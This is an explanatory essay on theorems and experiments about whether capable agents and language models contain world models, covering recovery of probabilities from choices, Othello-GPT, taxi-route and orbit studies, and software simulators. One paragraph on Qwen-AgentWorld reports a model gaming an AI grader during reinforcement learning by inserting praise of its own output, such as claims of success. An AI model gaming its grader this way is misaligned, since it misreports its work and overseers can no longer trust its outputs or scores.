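Suppose a delivery robot waiting at a kerb can hold out a flag, and that the next driver then stops 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the 70% can find it as follows:

1. The observer picks a number *k* and gives the robot an either-or goal about 25 tries with the flag. The robot succeeds if it starts by holding out the flag and drivers then stop on at most *k* of the 25 tries. It also succeeds if it starts by beeping and drivers then stop on more than *k* of them.
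2. The robot's first action shows which half of the goal it has chosen. That is all the observer needs, and the robot doesn't have to carry out the rest.
3. The observer repeats the question for every *k* from 0 to 25 and notes the smallest *k* at which the robot chooses "at most *k*". Call it *k\**.
4. The estimate of the probability is (k\* − ½)/25.

This works because the goal has no deadline and the robot can always get back to the kerb. However well the robot finds its way around, the number of drivers who stop is like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The robot only has to decide which half of the goal is more likely to come true. The best robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" where the two are about equally likely.

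| *k* | Chance of at most *k* stops | Chance of more than *k* stops | Choice of the best robot | Choice of a robot with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32% | 68% | More than 16 | More than 16 |
| 17 | 49% | 51% | More than 17 | Either |
| 18 | 66% | 34% | At most 18 | At most 18 |
| 19 | 81% | 19% | At most 19 | At most 19 |

The best robot switches at 18, which gives an estimate of 17.5/25, or exactly 0.70. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose either half when *k* is 17, because 49% is more than nine tenths of 51%. At 16 or 18, the less likely half falls below nine tenths of the other, so the robot must choose the more likely one. It therefore switches at 17 or 18, and the estimate is 0.66 or 0.70.

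The observer can do the same for every combination of state, action and outcome, and so recover the whole model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, and asking 26 questions about each makes 52,000. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search, which halves the range of *k* with each question, needs far fewer.

### How accurate the model must be

The theorem puts a limit on the error for any agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth *n*:

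|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try with the flag adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the kerb and holding out the flag and one for the outcome. The opening move adds one more, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51 and 250 tries make one of depth 501. With a failure rate of 0.1, the limits on the error are:

| True probability | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.031 |
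| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The limit of 0.097 is higher than the error of 0.04 in the worked example because the formula has to hold for every probability, depth and failure rate. Someone who estimated the 70% by watching 25 drivers would typically be off by nearly as much, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) or about 0.092. An agent that is good at goals of depth 51 must therefore contain an estimate of each probability roughly as accurate as one based on 25 tries of the action.

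This guarantee is weak for rare events. An error of 0.021 is about twice a probability of 0.01, so the agent may know nothing useful about something that happens once in a hundred tries. With 25 tries, the best agent makes the same choices for every probability from zero to about 2.7%, because no stops at all is then more likely than one or more. To guarantee an error below 0.005 for a one-in-a-hundred event, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth 881. A pedestrian's most important knowledge is about rare events, such as a driver ignoring a red light, and the theorem guarantees least about an agent's knowledge of such events.

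An agent that often fails can still have an accurate world model if its goals are deep enough. Raising the failure rate δ from 0.1 to 0.9 triples the upper bound on the model's error, and making the goals nine times as deep brings the bound back down. Richens and colleagues conclude that for any failure rate below 1, an agent that stays within that rate on sufficiently deep goals must have an arbitrarily accurate model.

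### Goals that end at the next step

The proof applies only to agents that can pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its behaviour puts no limit on what the probabilities could be, even if it always makes the best choice.

To do its job, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state. The proof uses the extreme case of a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then as good as any other, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities. Where actions do differ, its choices reveal only how they rank. A robot that prefers the flag to the beep because drivers stop more often for the flag may not know whether they stop 20% or 90% of the time.

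This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero rarely needed to look far ahead. An agent has little need to model the world when its task requires little foresight.

### Testing the method on a small world

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simplified version with queries about unbroken runs of successes or failures. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions in the environment.

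For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell only from 0.171 with goals of depth 10 to 0.155 with goals of depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031. Almost all of that improvement came by depth 100, and the remaining error probably came from gaps in what the agents had learned, which deeper goals couldn't fix.

The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions because each failed completely on some goals, which makes the guaranteed limit on error useless. The method still worked as long as the agents did well on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict.

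But each agent in this test had an explicit model. It estimated the probabilities from its random steps and planned with them, and the method then recovered those estimates from its choices. This shows that the method can extract a model the agent already has. A more telling test would use agents trained without an explicit model, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban.

### From "need" to "contain"

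The proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning list the paper under another title, *General agents need world models*, and with three authors instead of four (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later title, with "contain", is more accurate, because the proof shows only that the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. "Need" suggests the further claim that an agent would fail without a model to consult.

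Richens and colleagues go further in their discussion and claim that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true if it means that no training method can produce a general agent that lacks information about how its world works. But model-free training could still succeed, since an agent could pick up that information while learning from reward. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether designers have to build a model in. Richens and colleagues also argue that it removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models, because a general agent faces the difficulty of learning how the world works either way.

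### Agents that gamble and agents that can't see

Most trained policies, including OpenAI Five's, involve some randomness, and in most real situations the agent can't observe everything. The original theorem covers neither case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

For agents that choose at random, the observer looks for the *k* at which "at most *k*" becomes the more probable choice. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two halves of every goal by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser. With a probability of 0.7, 25 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.18, compared with 0.097 for an agent that doesn't choose at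 random.

The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every place looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random, and it will eventually have tried the action in the right place 25 times without noticing. It only has to get the opening choice right, which depends on the transition probability. The extension is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals refer to states the agent can't recognise, so it could reach one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be perfect while knowing nothing about the world.

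In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of its future observations, which an observer can recover by querying it repeatedly. (A "POMDP" is an environment that the agent sees only in part.) They assume that the observer can restart an episode and bring the agent back to the same history. The restarts don't have to be exact, because getting close to the same situation adds only a small, bounded error.

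Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can choose between two goals, seeing the driver fail to stop once or seeing a run of stops. If the driver stops 70% of the time, a single failure has a 30% chance, three stops in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance. The best robot therefore prefers three stops to one failure, but one failure to four stops. From these two choices, we can infer that the driver stops between about 68% and 72% of the time.

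### Bets and memory

All these results require the agent to do well on every goal in some set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced this requirement with good performance on average, which is easier to check and closer to how people measure AI systems. In his main set-up, the agent sees only part of its environment and bets on whether it will observe a certain event after a given series of actions.

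Suppose the event has a 75% chance. Betting on it wins 75% of the time, and betting against it wins 25%. If an agent bets against it with probability *w*, its win rate falls short of the best agent's by a fraction 2*w*/3. An agent whose loss on such bets averages 5% therefore bets the wrong way at most 7.5% of the time, so something inside it must distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

These bets don't reveal the probabilities, however. An agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proved that the same bets can be right throughout two environments with different probabilities. To find the probability an agent assigns to an event, an observer has to offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one must put the event's chance between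 70% and 80%.

Nayebi's result about memory has no counterpart in the original theorem. A pedestrian looking at a parked van may or may not have seen a cyclist ride behind it a moment ago. The view is the same either way, but she should bet that a cyclist will appear only if she saw one. An agent that does well on such bets must have a memory that differs between the two histories. OpenAI Five had to use its hidden state in a similar way for enemies who had walked into the fog.

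The knowledge an agent needs therefore depends on what its tasks test. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never require. For example, a pedestrian who never has to act on a prediction about cyclists doesn't need to keep track of them.

### Competence in some places only

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the original theorem assumes too much. They proved that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from only the current state and the goal can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 on every goal at every depth. Small weaknesses can compound as goals get deeper. If an agent does one kind of step 1% worse than the best possible agent, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the best agent's.

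This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies at whatever depth the agent is still competent. But it undermines the conclusion that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. Among agents of this kind, only a perfect one could meet that condition.

Lu, Wu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, a transition being a single combination of state, action and outcome. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its estimate of that transition must be good, even if its estimates of others are wrong. For small failure rates and moderate depths, their limit on the error is much tighter than the original formula's. In an example with a key and a door, their limit at depth 100 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original formula. Part of their limit depends only on the failure rate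 and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so the original formula eventually gives the tighter limit.

One test of the idea used a maze with 625 cells and agents that plan with a model learned from random walks. When a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the check, the agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

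The check compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or from records. It also discards transitions where the two disagree, which partly explains the low errors among those that remain. So it can show where an agent is reliable in a world people already understand, but people can't use it to discover how an unfamiliar world works.

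*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a similar but partial result. An agent that plans well with the actions a situation makes possible must encode an accurate model of those actions, but the theorem doesn't cover other actions. This is also a more believable picture of people. A commuter may know exactly how long the lights stay red at her own crossing without knowing how a combine harvester works.

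### An older theorem that proved less

The claim that competence requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a control tower does for an airport. Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy, which is low when outcomes vary little. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to a given state of the system.

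Their proof is short. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from one outcome to the other, so that their probabilities become more unequal, would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't the best possible. Any actions it mixes must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always take the same one without doing worse.

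The regulator then has a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call that rule a model of the system. They conclude that the brain, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

The good regulator theorem uses the word "model" very broadly. The rule "wait if any car is within fifty metres" would count as a model, but so would a rule that gives the same action in every state, as Richens and colleagues point out. A pedestrian who always waits follows such a rule, but nobody could learn anything about traffic from her. The theorem is still widely cited, though a LessWrong post, *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, reports that people dispute whether the 1970 paper shows what its title claims.

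Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their replacement theorem is that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. This covers more cases, but much of the model is now in the observer's interpretation.

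The theorem about general agents is stronger than both because it recovers numbers that can be checked against the world. Older theorems in decision theory show that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if they had certain beliefs, but those beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues observe that one can even assign beliefs to an agent that has learned nothing and acts completely at random. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the model it yields has to be approximately true.

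### Whether the agent uses its model

The theorem shows that the policy determines the model. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show what the agent uses the model for. In particular, it doesn't show that the agent plans.

Engineers could work out the best opening move for each of the 52,000 questions in the small world and store the answers in a table. An agent that looked up its opening moves there would pass the test, and an observer could reconstruct all the probabilities from the agent's moves. But the agent would never have predicted anything, because the engineers had already done the predicting.

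Unlike the decoders that Raiman and colleagues trained on OpenAI Five, the recovery method requires no training and uses only the agent's choices, so the information it recovers must come from the agent. But the method doesn't show where in the agent the information is stored or whether the agent can use it for any other purpose.

Storing answers in a table is also an unrealistic way to be general. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no agent could store an answer for each one. It would have to compute its answers from something far more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a truly general agent to contain a working model, but it depends on memory being limited, which isn't part of the theorem.

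### Goals that ask about probabilities

A critic could also object that the theorem's premises already contain its conclusion. Nobody can choose well between "at most 17 of 25 drivers will stop" and "more than 17 will" without some idea of how often drivers stop, and Cifuentes notes that the agent needs to understand almost nothing else for these goals. So defining a general agent as one that succeeds at them comes close to defining it as one that knows the probabilities.

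The reply is that ordinary decisions often have this form. The maintenance robot has to weigh its chance of repairing the machine against its chance of finding an engineer, and a pedestrian in a hurry weighs waiting against walking to the next crossing. An agent that couldn't compare such chances would often choose badly. But such decisions mostly require a rough comparison, while the theorem gets its precision from goals that repeat one action dozens or hundreds of times.

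People would probably fail the theorem's test of generality, because few could stay within 10% of the best possible performance on every goal of depth 51, including goals about things they have never tried. If people are generally intelligent, the definition is too demanding, and the theorem describes agents more uniformly competent than any that exist. Nayebi's version requires only good average performance, so it is more relevant to people and to machines like them.

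The theorem also excludes situations where a mistake can't be undone, because it assumes the agent can get from any state to any other. A pedestrian, for example, can't step in front of a van 25 times to see how often it brakes, the way a robot can hold out a flag 25 times. LeCun's case for world models is strongest in those situations.

### One goal, or a changed world

The theorem doesn't cover OpenAI Five, because its policy took no goal as an input. We can't give it a choice between the goals of losing more than 17 towers in 25 attacks and losing at most 17. The same applies to MuZero when it has learned a single game.

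Even the best policy for a single goal reveals something about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much someone who knows nothing about an environment would learn from seeing the best policy for a reward. For a very broad class of rewards, they would learn exactly *n* log *m* bits, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Such a world has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them. This shows how much the theorem depends on the agent having a variety of goals. The calculation assumes a perfect agent and leaves the nearly perfect one as an open question.

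An agent may also know how to reach every goal in its world but fail when that world changes. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one.

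The difference arises when two things change together. At a crossing with a button, pressing it is followed by a red light and stopped cars. A model that predicts both outcomes from the button is enough for any goal at that crossing, even if it doesn't include whether the cars stop because of the light or the light turns red because the cars have stopped. But if the bulb fails one night, a pedestrian needs to know which causes which, and she can't learn that from such a model.

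The theorem does guarantee some causal knowledge. Nayebi shows that if the agent's choices act as real interventions on the world, the recovered model covers what would happen if the agent took a given action. It doesn't in general cover what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the driver who stopped for the flag would also have stopped for the beep.

Mastering a game or simulator therefore isn't enough to ensure an accurate model of the real world. An agent that could reach every goal in a driving simulator would have to contain an accurate model of the simulator, including its errors about roads. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent could tell which parts of that model would hold on real roads.

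## Language models: does good prediction produce a model that holds in new situations?

No machine meets the conditions of the proof about general agents, but language models probably come closest. The same model can debug a program, plan a journey and explain a joke. Yet most of its training only teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Later training rewards useful answers, but it builds on what the model learned by predicting.

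Researchers who ask whether this produces a world model have reported three different findings, and people often treat them as one:

- **A state can be read out.** A probe can recover some fact about the world, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the network's internal activity.
- **The network uses the state.** If researchers change the stored fact, the output changes to match.
- **The model holds out of distribution.** It still gives the right predictions in situations unlike the training data.

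The decoders for OpenAI Five, for example, showed only that a state could be read out.

Researchers can't easily check whether an ordinary language model has learned a world model that holds in new situations, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world that its training text describes. They have therefore trained small language models on sequences from worlds they know completely, such as a board game, a street map and simulated solar systems.

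### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues wrote each game as a list of squares in the order of play and trained a small GPT network to predict the next square. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and it wasn't told that C4 is next to B4.

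The researchers trained the model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its top choice was then an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time in games that were not in its training data.

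Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A two-layer probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the network. A linear probe, the simpler kind that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent, was always wrong about more than 20%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Li and colleagues had a partial answer to this doubt. When they applied the two-layer probe to an untrained network, it was wrong about at least 25% of squares, so its accuracy on the trained network couldn't have come from the probe alone.

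Neel Nanda and colleagues largely settled the matter in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), using the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white, and a linear probe could then read the board. These labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both colours, so the network can use one procedure for every turn.

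A probe can score high accuracy without tracking flips, because many squares are empty or hold discs that never changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a board on which no disc ever flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that board's accuracy and 100%, so the network must keep track of the flips. For example, if the no-flip board got 87.5% of squares right, a probe that got 99% right would close 11.5 of the remaining 12.5 percentage points, or 92%.

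To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They read the current board with a probe.
2. They picked one disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. They ran the next layer. It partly restored the white disc, because it also drew on unedited activity from earlier moves, so they made the same edit again, and continued to the last layer.
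4. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

The network now predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

Other networks show the same result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, and all of them reached up to 99% accuracy in a test that matched their activity to the board without labelled examples. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear representation of the board appears even in a single-layer network. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in networks that had learned several versions of the rules, and a probe for ordinary Othello could edit the boards of a variant game with similar accuracy.

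Othello-GPT therefore contains an implicit world model as defined here. Adding a legal move to the list changes the network's internal representation of the board accordingly. The network has no strategy because it was trained on random moves.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Choosing legal next steps is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand squares high, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

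Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, northwest, east". The public records give only pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers filled in the routes in three ways. One set of rides took the shortest route, and another took the shortest route after random changes to each street's length, as if traffic varied. The third set wandered at random. They trained separate transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on each set.

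All the models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of places that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated places consistently. Two rides that reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination can continue in the same ways. A "compression" score measures how well a model's predictions reflect this. A "distinction" score measures whether a model finds the continuations that are possible in one situation but not in another. A perfect map would score 1 on both.

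The researchers also tested detours by replacing the model's turn with another legal one at random moments. The model had to continue from there, and they made sure it could still reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
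| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because a single unexpected turn seems to have been enough to make a ride fail in most cases. The shortest-route training rides average about 40 tokens, so if 1% of turns are detours, only about a third of rides should include one, and nearly a third of rides failed.

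The researchers also tried to draw a street map from each model's routes. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map included streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to perfect routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the error rate alone doesn't explain the difference.

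Random routes were far better training data than sensible ones, probably because a model trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Random data also worked better in Othello. The network trained on random games produced nearly perfect games even when Vafa and colleagues forced moves on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games leave out most of the positions a model would need in training, because expert players avoid them.

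### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and found a much better map than its routes suggested. They could identify the network's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also identify where a move would lead for 89.2% of the street moves they tested.

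The researchers checked that the network used this map by editing its activity to change the taxi's encoded position. For example, if the taxi was one turn west of its destination and should go east, they edited the activity to encode the intersection one turn to the south, from which it should go north. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the right turn for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection.

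The network also has activity that encodes the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

They traced the illegal turns to the way the network stores its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can outweigh it, and a turn that is legal there may be impossible at the taxi's actual position. Most such confusions are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. The signal weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such rides were common in the map-drawing test, where half the destinations were at least 32 moves away, but extremely rare in training, where rides typically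 started nine moves from their goal.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides with only legal turns in the map-drawing test rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in the harsher version of the detour test, which forces the turn the model ranks lowest, rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but more than a quarter of detoured rides still failed. Researchers can read an accurate map out of this network and show that the network uses it, yet its behaviour still becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

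The reply does not hold for the models trained on shortest routes. In one of these, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position to the same standard for only 12.7% of intersections, and the model never completed the harsher detour test. The network's design also matters, though less than its data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from using more layers. It also describes training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, which is similar to what MuZero's dynamics function does. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, this extra goal raised the share of street moves they could read from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised success on detours by only one percentage point.

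### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes apples fall and causes tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this history to ask whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

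They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It succeeded almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for). The researchers then tested what it had learned with an "inductive bias probe". Despite its name, this doesn't read anything out of the network. It tests what the network guesses when it has to learn something new from very little data:

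1. Choose a candidate world model. In Newton's physics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up 100 small tasks of 100 examples each, in which the right answer is a simple function of that state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network briefly on each task. This extra training is called fine-tuning.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new examples. If the network relies on Newton's state, two planets in similar states should get similar answers from every copy, and planets in very different states should usually get different ones.
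5. Compare the pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The network did badly. Its answers were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers, and repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same procedure found the correct law all five times for the oracle.

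Copies of a network trained to predict Othello moves often got the board wrong when fine-tuned to write it out, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Like MuZero's model, the network had kept enough information for the task it was trained on. That information can still be useful for other tasks. A transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without that pretraining.

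### Replies to the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the data represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. It learned this only partly, and it can't compute gravity without good distances.

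Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the training data so that the network learned to correct its own mistakes. The network then predicted orbits well from their shape, as Kepler did. With 100 past positions as input, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse (R² about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the probe could read the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

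There is a simple reason why two positions bring out the force. Over a short interval Δt, a planet of mass *m* moves approximately according to

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (F/m) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore has to compute the last term. This shows that a transformer can compute Newton's force when the task all but requires it. It is weaker evidence that a language model would learn to do so without that pressure. Liu and colleagues also found that the Kepler network made better long-range predictions, so training on prediction alone does not favour the Newtonian network. They suspect only the Newtonian kind would cope with unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

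In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes the network and can destroy what the test is supposed to measure. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe, the probe's outputs followed Newton's inverse-square pattern on unfamiliar data, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. They found that the fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas, since three of the five contain a mass and no distance.

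The two sides are partly answering different questions. Internò and colleagues show that probes can read information about gravity out of the network. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that such probes can't show which of several readable states a network relies on, and their own test measures whether the network applies the information to a new task. Engineers also commonly adapt models by fine-tuning them, so information that fine-tuning destroys is of little use to them. But a failure under fine-tuning isn't evidence that the network never contained the information.

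### Tests on stronger models

All these networks are small and were trained on only one kind of data, while a large language model has also been trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the other 440 values. The instructions didn't mention that the values were forces. Across five solar systems, most of the answers were poor. This tests whether a model recognises gravity in unlabelled numbers, not whether it can apply the law when asked.

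More recent tests also find weaknesses. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models that take in both images and text, including two closed frontier models. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about scenes but struggled with Newtonian quantities such as forces. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents, some built on GPT-5, a separate world model to consult before acting, but the agents failed to use it well.

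So some of the weaknesses lasted into 2026, but these studies don't repeat the taxi or orbit tests on the strongest models of late 2026. The replies re-examined small networks like the original ones, so it is still unknown whether a frontier model has a consistent map of Manhattan.

### Training a language model to predict software

Zhu notes that a language model can get better at predicting the results of actions if it trains directly on records of those results. Alibaba's Qwen team tried this on a large scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduced two language models that predict how software will respond to an agent. If the agent types a command, the model writes what the terminal would show. If the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone, the model writes a description of the next screen. The predictions depend on the action, so these are explicit world models.

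The models cover terminals, software engineering, web search, calls to outside tools, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. Their training data included more than 10 million recorded sequences of actions and responses. They first learned to predict the responses as ordinary text, then trained on about 7,000 examples with written-out reasoning, and finally went through reinforcement learning on about 92,000 more. Most of the reward in this last stage came from another language model that graded the predictions, and the model in training learned to raise its score by inserting praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully. The team countered this partly by adding fixed rules that check whether an answer is correct.

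The team also built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from what strong agents did in real environments. It contains 2,170 prediction tasks, and a language model grades each prediction against the real response on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. Qwen-AgentWorld's base model scored 54.7. General models with no special training as simulators did almost as well, which suggests that they already contain a good deal of implicit knowledge about software. Web search was the hardest domain by far, with a best score of only 37.8, because search results are hard to predict.

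### Practising in simulated software

It matters more whether practising inside such a model makes an agent better at real tasks. For web search, the team had the model simulate 1,000 invented worlds, including one where 430 people have migrated to Mars by 2030, and produce search results and news articles to match. An agent trained by searching in these worlds, without using a real search engine. For tasks that involve outside tools, the team compared a plain simulation with a controlled one, in which they instructed the simulator to produce difficulties such as intermittent errors and incomplete results.

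| Real-world test | Before practice | Plain simulation | Controlled simulation | Practice with a live search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch (web search) | 34.0 | – | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| Tool Decathlon (outside tools) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 | – |
| MCPMark (outside tools) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 | – |

In this experiment, the agent that practised only in simulated worlds did better on real searches than one that practised with a live search engine, because the simulator's designers could make practice harder where it helped. They left full answers out of the search results, so the agent learned to open pages and read them, and the number of pages it opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0. The agent that used a live engine often found enough in the short previews, and its number fell to 1.5.

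The simulator's main weakness, getting facts wrong, also matters less in invented worlds. Factual errors about the real world would teach an agent falsehoods, but simulated results about an invented Mars colony only have to be consistent. The plain simulations of outside tools, which had to match real tools, gave little or no benefit because, according to the Qwen team, the simulator lacked the information it needed to respond faithfully.

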